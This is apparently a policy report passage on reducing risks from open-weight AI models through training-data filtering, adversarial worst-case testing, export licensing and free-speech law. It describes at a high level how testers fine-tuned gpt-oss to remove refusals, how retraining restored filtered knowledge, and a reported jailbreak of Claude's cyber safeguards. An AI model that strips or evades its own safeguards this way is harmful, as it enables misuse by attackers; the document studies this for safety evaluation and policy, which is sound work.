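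The models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers tested knowledge rather than practical ability. Nobody knows whether the gap would hold in a model several hundred times larger that can infer missing facts from related ones. The resistance is also limited. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not a lot, since anyone equipped to run 100 could run more. They think good training material would be the bigger obstacle, and note that WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their data and tests.

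Filtering therefore makes misuse harder. It should stop an amateur working alone more reliably than a state weapons programme, which has its own experts and needs the model less.

The team published its models but, as a precaution, withheld the documents it had filtered out of the training data. Any developer that filters its data ends up with a similar collection, sorted by subject, which someone could use to teach a model what was left out. The developer has to delete that collection or restrict access to it, even if it releases everything else openly.

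### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

In February 2025, the Arc Institute in California and its partners released Evo 2, a DNA model trained on trillions of letters of genetic code instead of text. Biologists use it to predict the effects of mutations and to design new sequences. Its developers published the weights, code and training data, but they first left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data. Eukaryotes include animals, plants and fungi.

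Deciding what to exclude was easier here than in *Deep Ignorance*. Genetic databases label each genome with the organism it comes from, so the developers didn't have to guess whether a document was dangerous. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. That choice proved useful in September 2025, when a team at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported using Evo models to design 16 phages that worked in the laboratory. Such phages might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

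Evo 2 did poorly on the excluded viruses in its developers' own tests, as they had hoped. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) later found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that further training could restore some of the missing ability, although the retrained model was still a weak predictor.

The argument that training material is scarce is also weaker here, because scientists share viral genomes in public databases so that others can track outbreaks and develop vaccines. Closing those databases would do far more harm than the filter prevents.

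The exclusion was still worth making. It means users need some skill and effort to make Evo 2 useful for work on human viruses, and it doesn't affect the model's use in most of biology. It does leave vaccine researchers and people who study crop diseases with a poor tool for legitimate work. A separate model for approved users could serve them, but whoever ran it would have to prevent a leak like Meta's with Llama.

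### OpenAI tests a deliberately worsened gpt-oss

A developer that has trained its model to refuse harmful requests still needs to know what the model could do once someone removes the refusals. Most developers of open models had tested only the version they were about to publish. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI also tested what a well-equipped attacker might turn it into.

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model until it reached the "High" level in the company's own safety framework, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological threat. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

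*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve the model but couldn't build one like it from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking, and never published those versions.

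In biology, the worsened model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on three of the company's four tests and one point above it on the fourth. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level. On tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, the worsened model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above a version of DeepSeek-R1 with web access. The hacking version did no better than o3 on any test, and neither model got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

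OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field. On the second question, the company found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues accepted that releasing the model might slightly increase biological risk, and OpenAI released it.

The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an open model is more dangerous than a closed one of equal ability. The researchers partly allowed for this in biology by using a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who gets around its safeguards. The comparison with other open models comes closer to measuring marginal risk. The gpt-oss model given hostile training was generally the strongest of these in biology, but the researchers hadn't given the others the same training, so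 the comparison probably overstated its lead.

#### What halving the biology data did

OpenAI had also filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. To see whether the cut had any effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two scored about the same.

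Halving the biology text hadn't made the model noticeably safer, but the researchers saw some hope in this. If twice as much text made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by adding some back. A simpler explanation is that halving a dataset is a poor way to remove knowledge, because a fact that appears in forty documents still appears in about twenty. O'Brien and colleagues removed everything their filter flagged, and their models did lack the knowledge it targeted.

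#### What the test was worth

The test used computing time and some of OpenAI's specialists' time, and it gave the company a much better reason to publish than a low score from a model that refuses to answer would have. Few attackers have training tools as good as OpenAI's, which makes the result somewhat more reassuring. Smaller developers may be unable to afford the same test, but a regulator or a public testing centre could run it for them.

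The result is still a worst-case estimate that could be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and basic tools, and that better tools might get more out of the model. Anyone who kept the weights can try new methods on them for years. OpenAI's finding on hacking is also of little use for judging a release in 2026, now that open models can complete much of a simulated attack on a company network.

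Wallace and colleagues also worry that small marginal risks can add up, and OpenAI at least checked gpt-oss against both a fixed threshold and competing models.

### Moonshot trims Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it disclosed a comparison of the model with and without a safety measure, which developers rarely do. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

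Moonshot then tested both versions in-house. Each task gave the model a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and up to three attempts to exploit it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores, along with one for a competing open model.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
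| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training raised the score by 57 points in the version that kept the security material and by 48 points in the version that people can download, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. Someone moving from K3 to K3.1 Pro still gets a far better hacking tool.

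One reason is that Moonshot filtered late. According to Moonshot AI, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training on top, so whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining was still there. Another reason is that hacking skill is harder to separate from useful skills than knowledge of a virus is. A model that understands large programs, uses a command line and keeps trying after an error has most of the skills needed to exploit a security flaw.

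The table also suggests that the removal may have slightly reduced marginal risk. K3.1 Pro is slightly behind DeepSeek's open model, V4.1-Flash, on this test, but would have been ahead without the removal. If criminals could already use V4.1-Flash, the version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot published added less to what they could do than the unfiltered one would have. This evidence comes from a single test that Moonshot designed and ran.

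Moonshot's stated aim was more modest than the headlines implied. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company doesn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Open models usually trail closed ones by three to seven months, so a developer could meet this standard just by remaining behind. The standard would constrain a developer only if its open model caught up with the best closed ones.

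Ordinary users appear to have lost little. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. People who defend software probably lost more. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations check old programs that get little attention, and people doing that work want a model that can determine whether a flaw is exploitable.

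#### Twelve days between announcement and weights

Moonshot announced the model on 23 October and published the weights about twelve days later. In the earlier worked example, where a release adds 20 attacks a month, that delay would prevent about eight attacks, or none if V4.1-Flash was just as useful to criminals.

The delay could also have given outsiders time to test the model while Moonshot could still hold the weights back. But twelve days is short for that, and the company had promised a date before it knew what the testers would find. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that the British and American government institutes had tested the predecessor, K3. According to CAISI, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits from known flaws. That is close to the 33.3% on Moonshot's own test, but the tasks differ,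 so the match is weak evidence that the company's other figures are right. No comparable government assessment of K3.1 Pro seems to have appeared by early December.

Now that the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can test how good the released model is at hacking. To check what the filtering achieved, they would also need the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has good reason to keep private. Moonshot could let a government institute test both versions on Moonshot's servers, and a regulator could reasonably ask for such a test before accepting filtering as a reason to publish.

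A stricter filter might start in pretraining and remove much more security material. O'Brien and colleagues showed that this can work for biology, where a small share of documents contains the dangerous knowledge. For hacking, a filter strong enough to reduce 81% to K3's level might also remove much of the coding ability that people download the model for. Until someone shows otherwise, a developer whose model is too good at cyberattacks to publish should assume that filtering won't make it safe enough, and keep the weights on its own servers.

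## Requiring an export licence for publication

Governments can make that decision instead of leaving it to the developer. Under export control law, officials in the United States and the Netherlands have told people to get a licence before publishing information, even when no physical goods were crossing a border. The US government has since applied this law to AI models through a January 2025 rule, which it never enforced, and a June 2026 order, which it enforced.

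### How posting a file can be an export

A government that restricts missile exports also wants to restrict exports of the blueprints, so US rules cover technical information as well as goods. They treat information as exported once a foreigner receives it. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Foreigners can open any public website, so officials can argue that posting a file exports it to every country at once.

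On that argument, a chemistry professor would need a licence to publish a textbook. The rules avoid this by exempting published information. One reason is that a foreign government can buy the textbook, so a licence would keep nothing from it. Another is that researchers depend on open exchange, and a 1985 presidential directive required agencies to leave fundamental research unrestricted unless they classified it. Requiring permission to publish would also invite a challenge under free speech law.

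Two departments run the system, and they disagree about how information becomes public. The Commerce Department, which handles dual-use goods, usually treats information as public once it is published. The State Department, which handles weapons, has held that weapons data posted online isn't public unless the government approved its release first. It proposed adding this requirement to its regulations in June 2015 but never adopted the change.

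Oddly, under Commerce's approach, a company may need a licence to send a controlled design to one customer in Brazil but not to post the same design for the whole world.

### The gun files, 2013 to 2021

On 8 May 2013, the State Department wrote to Defense Distributed about ten files, including those for the Liberator pistol, an adapter for turning an oil filter into a silencer, and a rifle sight. The department said the company might have exported weapons data without permission, and asked it to take the files down and apply for a ruling on each. The company applied that June. Almost two years later, the department ruled that some of the files, including the Liberator's, needed a licence.

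By then Defense Distributed had sued. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let it publish while the case went on. A federal judge in Texas refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the refusal by two votes to one.

The majority compared the harm each possible mistake would cause. Wrongly refusing the injunction would delay the company's publication, but wrongly granting it would leave new files online forever, even if the government later won. The judges pointed out that the 2013 files were still available on sites such as The Pirate Bay. They were more concerned about what the company planned to post next, such as files for milling the central part of an AR-15 rifle. They decided the appeal on this balance of harms and left open whether the licence requirement violated free speech. The dissenting judge, Edith Jones, thought they should have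 addressed that question.

The same reasoning would help a government that wanted to hold back model weights during a lawsuit, because releasing them is just as hard to reverse. It would help less if an equivalent model were already online.

The government had won at every stage, but in June 2018 it settled. It agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its gun files and to pay almost $40,000 towards the company's costs. Officials were already planning to move most civilian firearms from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's, and the settlement released the files from State's control before that move. State issued the permission on 27 July, and the company put the files back online.

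Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later. Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the permission the next day, and the company took the files down again. In November 2019 he ruled that the department had acted unlawfully. It had argued for years that publishing the files would threaten national security, then reversed itself without a proper explanation. It had also failed to give Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires before an item comes off the weapons list. The ruling concerned procedure, so the government could have tried again with a proper explanation and notice to Congress.

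It did so in January 2020, with full regulations for the move to Commerce. Commerce's usual exemption for published information would have exempted the gun files completely, so Commerce wrote a special rule for them. Posting a file online requires a licence if a printer or milling machine can use the file directly to make a complete gun, or its frame or receiver, the part that US law treats as the gun. Written instructions stay exempt.

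The states sued again, and a second judge in Seattle kept the gun files under the State Department's control. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned his order, also by two votes to one. It held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the government's decisions to add weapons to the list or remove them. Commerce's special rule then applied.

| Period | Federal position | What people could download |
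|---|---|---|
| Early May 2013 | No order yet | The Liberator and other files, from Defense Distributed's own site |
| May 2013 to July 2018 | State requires a licence | Copies on The Pirate Bay and mirror sites, and new designs by other people |
| 27 to 31 July 2018 | State permits publication | Defense Distributed's files, from its own site again |
| August 2018 to spring 2021 | Court orders keep State's requirement in place | Copies and new designs elsewhere; from 2020, also Defense Distributed's files for customers it had checked |
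| From spring 2021 | Commerce requires a licence for printer-ready files | Much the same |

The legal position changed four times in eight years, and the Liberator files were available throughout. The licence requirement restrained Defense Distributed, a publicly known company with a business to lose, but had little effect on designers who hid their identities or lived abroad. The FGC-9 carbine, for example, came out in March 2020, when the State Department's stricter licence requirement still covered such files. Its main designer worked under a pseudonym in Germany.

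### A licence for the bird flu paper

In 2012, the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised H5N1 paper from Rotterdam to *Science* in Washington, because European Union rules cover technology for making certain dangerous pathogens more dangerous. He objected that this was censorship, but applied under protest in April. The government approved the application within days.

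Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he had never needed an export licence. EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem found that neither exemption applied. The judges held that the experiments weren't basic research because they had a practical aim. They also held that the information wasn't already public, because Fouchier had combined known methods to produce something new. The court read the exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to stop the spread of weapons.

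Virologists elsewhere in Europe worried that they would need government permission to publish ordinary papers on dangerous viruses. They never got a clear answer. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence, because Erasmus had already received one and so had nothing to gain from the appeal.

The case shows that export licences are poorly suited to publication. Officials normally look at who will receive a shipment, so they can approve a hospital in Canada and refuse a front company. A published paper has no list of recipients, so the Dutch officials could only approve every future reader or none. The US biosecurity board had been unable to solve the same problem a few weeks earlier. Officials licensing open weights would also have to approve every future user or none.

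### How the US relaxed its encryption rules

In the 1990s the State Department let people send a printed book of encryption code abroad but required a licence for a disk with the same code. The engineer Phil Karn confirmed this in 1994 by asking the department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with program listings in the back. Supporters of PGP, Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, therefore printed its code as books, shipped them to Europe, and had volunteers scan thousands of pages back into a working program.

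Big companies couldn't use such tricks, so they sold weaker encryption to foreign customers. They lost business because foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In 2015, after the policy had ended, security researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak versions, and that attackers could force a browser to use one and then break the encryption.

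President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, and the department dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000. By then the industry had lobbied for years and the government had lost in court to Daniel Bernstein, the graduate student who wanted to publish his own program. Under the new rules, anyone could post publicly available encryption code if they emailed the government the web address, and they didn't have to check who downloaded it. Commerce ended the email requirement for most such code in 2021.

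The government kept some control over custom products and sales to foreign governments, where a seller knows the buyer. It gave up control where it could no longer affect who had the technology, in effect judging that the marginal risk had become small. Strong encryption now protects everyone's bank transfers, but it also protects criminals' messages, a loss that intelligence agencies and police had warned about.

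### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it was the first US rule to put model weights on an export control list. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Companies needed a licence to send the weights of such a model abroad, with broad exceptions for firms based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

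Commerce exempted published weights, explaining that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish without a licence outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal a model when a better one was free. This second exemption put the marginal risk argument into law, and it meant that the controls would cover fewer closed models as open models improved.

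The rule therefore had the same oddity as the exemption for published information. A developer might need a licence to place a copy of its weights in a data centre in India, but could upload them to Hugging Face without one. Commerce could defend the difference because the most capable models were closed and their developers wanted to keep them closed. For those developers, the rule mainly affected where they could store copies.

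The rule attracted opposition from several directions. Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* objected that the controls would hold back innovation and hurt American businesses. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for Commerce, formally repealed it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau confirmed there that it had never enforced the rule, so there is no practical experience to show whether licensing closed weights would have worked.

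### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the bureau ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the legal site Lawfare, officials cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check the nationality of every user, so it switched both models off for everyone.

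The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. As Harvard Law Review points out, the letter relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but covered the citizens of every country. The bureau didn't explain in the letter what military use it meant to prevent.

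The main legal difficulty is whether using a hosted model counts as receiving it. A user types a question and gets an answer, and never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review gives several reasons to doubt that this is an export:

- Commerce stated in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not the same as receiving it.
- The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.
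- Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program, as opposed to its readable source code, is not a deemed export, although a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from one to the other.

The government's best reply is that a competitor could obtain much of what the weights contain without downloading them. It could do this by distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another approach, treating an individual answer as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and mentioned no particular answers.

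According to Harvard Law Review, handing over the weights themselves probably would count as an export. The legal basis for control is therefore stronger for weights than for hosted access, until the developer publishes the weights and the exemption applies. In practice, however, restrictions on hosted access are easier to enforce. Anthropic could obey the letter within hours because it ran the models on servers it controlled. The same letter would have achieved nothing if Anthropic had published the weights in May.

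The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the law protects the models and their answers as informational material. Commerce allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 a few days later and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests. McCann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that the suspension lasted 19 days and that the models came back with new safeguards.

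If the jailbreak was as serious as officials feared, switching the models off allowed time to fix it, and no government could have switched off an open model. But the directive was crude, because nationality had little to do with the danger. The jailbreak would have worked as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. An order to fix the flaw or suspend the model would have addressed the danger directly.

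It also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run without regard to borders. A day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's open model Qwen. Training a model takes longer than a day or two, so these releases can't have been entirely the market response that Lawfare describes. Still, a bank in São Paulo had just seen that the US government could cut it off from a hosted American model without warning, which nobody could do with a model already on the bank's own machines.

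### Where export controls can still work

Khawam spent more than a decade as a State Department lawyer and advised on export controls there. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), he argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Export controls can still reduce the risk, he says, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning things that users still need after the weights are public and that a government can control.

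To work, a licence for the file itself has to be required before the first upload and has to bind everyone able to make an equivalent. The spread of the Liberator files and PGP supports the first requirement.

The second half depends on how much else the user needs. Anyone with a copy of PGP needed only an ordinary computer to run it, so there was nothing else to control. The largest open models need expensive chips, and the United States and its allies dominate the supply of the best chips. The bureau's rule of November 2026 reflects this. It repealed the old controls on weights but required new licences for advanced chips going to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. Such a rule may slow the training of the next open model, but it does much less to restrict a small model that already runs on a laptop.

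Export law can also be used against a foreign developer. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration has reportedly considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would require a licence to supply it with American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Listing Moonshot could hurt the company and make its next model harder to train, but people would keep the models it has already published.

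### China's part in the decision

A US licence requirement for publishing weights would not cover the strongest open models, which are now Chinese. Foreign users who were refused an American open model could download a better one from China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that Washington should instead make safer open models a national priority, and warns that it will otherwise cede the field to China. Those safer models would give users another option, but criminals could still choose the Chinese ones.

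Washington can't stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, but Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government certainly can. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

Officials also had reasons to welcome these releases. According to Webster, open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and talent to Chinese startups, and undercut expensive American competitors. They also suit companies that struggle to serve many users while training their next model because they are short of chips.

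Webster thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness with security. Many observers thought Xi Jinping had settled the matter in a July 2026 speech, when he called for encouraging open source. But his next point was about security and controllability, and the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates large language models.

He doubts that dissidents with open models worry the Party much, since it closely monitors the platforms they would need to reach an audience, and the best models take costly hardware to run. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to change the Party's position. Reuters had reported that same July that officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to the most advanced models.

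On 16 October China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls cover installing a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not letting foreigners use it through an app or API. This is almost the reverse of the American directive in June, which restricted foreigners' use of hosted models. The Chinese distinction fits the usual meaning of export better, because a user of a hosted model doesn't receive the technology.

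Under the draft, technology that is already public falls outside the controls, and a company that wants to publish restricted technology as open source receives an automatic licence. The ministry explained on 凤凰网 that it will basically issue these licences as soon as companies file. This resembles the American encryption rule of 2000, which let people publish once they had notified the government.

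*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long-standing support for openness. As written, the draft would restrict very little. But officials would learn of each release of restricted technology, and they would have a procedure they could tighten later by making the licence less automatic. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the ministry prepares the final version.

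The draft's lists of restricted and banned technologies could matter more than the licence. The draft restricts AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, which a company could still publish with an automatic licence, but it bans the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ban would also cover core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. A strong coding model can both find flaws and write attacks, as GLM-5.3 does. If officials decided that such a model contained the banned technology, its developer could not export it under any licence.

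So far the draft has not stopped a major release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the ministry published the draft, and put the weights online in early November, before the consultation closed on the 15th. Moonshot had removed security material from the model's training. A week was too short to do this in response to the published draft, but the ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand, so Moonshot may have known what was coming.

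Even a strict Chinese licence would serve Chinese priorities. Officials might block a model that could attack Chinese power stations and allow one that mainly helped fraudsters abroad. Other governments would have no say in these decisions, just as Anthropic's foreign customers had none in June. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, where they could raise the subject. Agreeing on which weights to withhold would be much harder, because each government would have to trust the other's tests and give up the advantages of releasing first.

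## Testing a publication ban against free speech law

An American developer that needs a licence to publish weights can challenge the requirement in court, as Daniel Bernstein did over his encryption program. It would argue that the requirement violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. No US court appears to have decided whether weights count as speech, so both sides would argue from rulings on encryption programs, a tool for copying DVDs, printable guns and an article about the hydrogen bomb.

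### What a court has to decide

A court first asks whether the First Amendment covers the material. The amendment doesn't cover all communication. When two companies fix prices by email, for example, no judge would ask whether competition law violates their freedom of speech. If the First Amendment doesn't cover model weights, the government needs little more than a rational reason to restrict them.

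If it does cover them, whether the restriction survives depends heavily on which kind of scrutiny the court applies. Courts use strict scrutiny when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must then show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, and it usually loses. Courts use intermediate scrutiny when a law has another purpose and restricts speech only as a side effect. The government must then show an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law may not burden speech more than that interest requires. A man who burned his draft card in protest lost under this test in 1968 because the government needed the cards to run the draft.

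A government order or licence rule that stops speech before publication is called a prior restraint, and courts distrust it more than a law that punishes people afterwards. Someone prosecuted after publishing gets a trial, and the public can read the work and judge whether the prosecution was fair. If an official blocks the work beforehand, the public may never find out what it contained.

In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the majority, wrote that he could not be sure publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

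Courts can be this strict partly because they can often deal with harmful speech later, for instance by awarding damages for libel. The government's best argument for acting before publication is that courts can do much less about weights that are already online. But the government lost its case against the newspapers even though they could not have recalled their articles either.

### The hydrogen bomb article

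In 1979 Howard Morland, an anti-nuclear activist, wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced the design together from public sources. The Department of Energy sued to block publication, arguing that US law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out.

Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article alone, but he thought it might help a country that was already trying. He banned publication while the case went on, reasoning that a mistaken ban would take away some of the magazine's freedom of speech, while mistakenly allowing the article might lead to nuclear war. The Fifth Circuit weighed the two possible mistakes in much the same way when it ruled on gun files in 2016.

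Warren's order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a programmer who had worked out much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No appeals court decided whether Warren was right, so his order doesn't bind other judges.

Government lawyers would probably still cite the case to defend a ban on weights, because a judge stopped a publication over what readers might build. The case also illustrates how little such an order achieves when other people have the same information. The order applied to the magazine, and Hansen was free to write his letter.

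### What courts held about encryption and DVD software

According to Lawfare, the State Department refused to let Bernstein publish his encryption program or his academic paper about it. In 1996 a federal judge in California, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that his source code was speech and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. Another program has to translate it into object code before a computer can run it.

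In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed with Patel by two votes to one. Judge Krause, who reviewed these cases in her 2026 ruling on gun files, points out that the majority relied on how cryptographers used source code, which was to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work. The majority gave no opinion on object code because nobody had shown that people used it to express anything. The dissenting judge thought even source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine.

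The Ninth Circuit then agreed to hear the case again before more judges and withdrew its opinion. The rehearing never took place because the government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000. The most famous ruling that code is speech is therefore not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs he had written for teaching. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, whether or not a particular piece of code has an expressive use. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court also held that intermediate scrutiny applied, because code performs functions as well as expressing ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

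Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted a program called DeCSS that removed the encryption from DVDs. Eight film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that bans such tools. In November 2001 the Second Circuit held that whether code is speech depends on its audience. Under its ruling, code that one programmer shares with another is speech, what a program communicates to an ordinary user sometimes is, and a programmer's instructions to a computer never are. The court also counted object code shared between programmers as speech, because a skilled person can learn something from it.

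The court still ruled against Corley. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban because the law targeted DeCSS's function, unlocking DVDs. The trial judge had been troubled by the argument that DeCSS was already widely available online, but he barred Corley from posting it or knowingly linking to copies elsewhere. A government could cite that decision to defend a ban on publishing weights that people can already download from another site.

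### New Jersey bans gun files

In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute certain files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. The law covers digital instructions that someone may use to program a 3D printer to make a gun, a magazine or a gun part. Distributing includes selling, sharing, displaying and advertising the files. The offence is a second-degree crime, which normally carries five to ten years in prison. The law also bans unlicensed people from printing guns.

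Unlike the licensing rule Bernstein fought, this law doesn't require anyone to submit a file for approval. But a publisher facing ten years in prison may withhold a file just as it would if an official had refused permission. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, challenged the law, and from 2020 Defense Distributed screened its downloads to comply with it.

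Much of the lawsuit was about which court should hear it. The plaintiffs sued in Texas, where a judge transferred the claims against New Jersey's attorney general to a federal court in New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit ruled that the transfer was wrong and had the Texas court ask for the case back, but the New Jersey court refused. The New Jersey court dismissed the case in 2023 and offered the plaintiffs a chance to add facts about their files, but they declined and appealed.

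#### The ruling of 12 February 2026

Three Third Circuit judges unanimously upheld the dismissal. Krause, who wrote the opinion, agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but said it doesn't cover all code. Someone who challenges a law has to show that the restricted use of code communicates ideas. The First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose, use or intent.

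She argued that an act doesn't become speech because it can teach people how to do it. Robbing a bank may teach others how to rob one, but it is still a crime. If all code were automatically protected, laws against spreading ransomware would also raise a free speech problem. She also rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to music. Playing or writing music is always expressive, she wrote, and writing a score can't by itself carry out a purely practical task.

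She herself compared gun files to pilots' charts, which courts have treated as products, more like a compass than a book, even though they contain information. The comparison is a little awkward because pilots read charts, whereas a printer processes a gun file. It suggests that even something people can read may fall outside the First Amendment if they use it mainly as a tool.

A court applying the ruling has to look at five things:

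1. The technical nature of the code, for instance whether it is source code or object code.
2. How people use it in practice.
3. Who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine.
4. Its purpose, which may be to do something, to express an idea, or both.
5. What it communicates, if anything.

The court never applied these factors to the gun files because the plaintiffs gave it too little information about them. Their complaint listed file types without explaining which ones a printer could use, or how. It mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator, which could have meant printable parts or a history of the pistol, and New Jersey doesn't ban such a history. The plaintiffs also claimed that every file had scientific, artistic and political value, but didn't say what any file expressed. The judges acknowledged that gun designs may not fit neatly into the division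 between source code and object code, and left that question for another case.

The plaintiffs' other claims also failed. They argued that the law was too vague, because a file that is useless to one programmer may be useful to another. Krause replied that the test is whether the file can program a printer to make a gun, which a jury can decide. The plaintiffs also claimed that the law violated the right to bear arms, but they hadn't said that it had stopped anyone who tried to print a gun.

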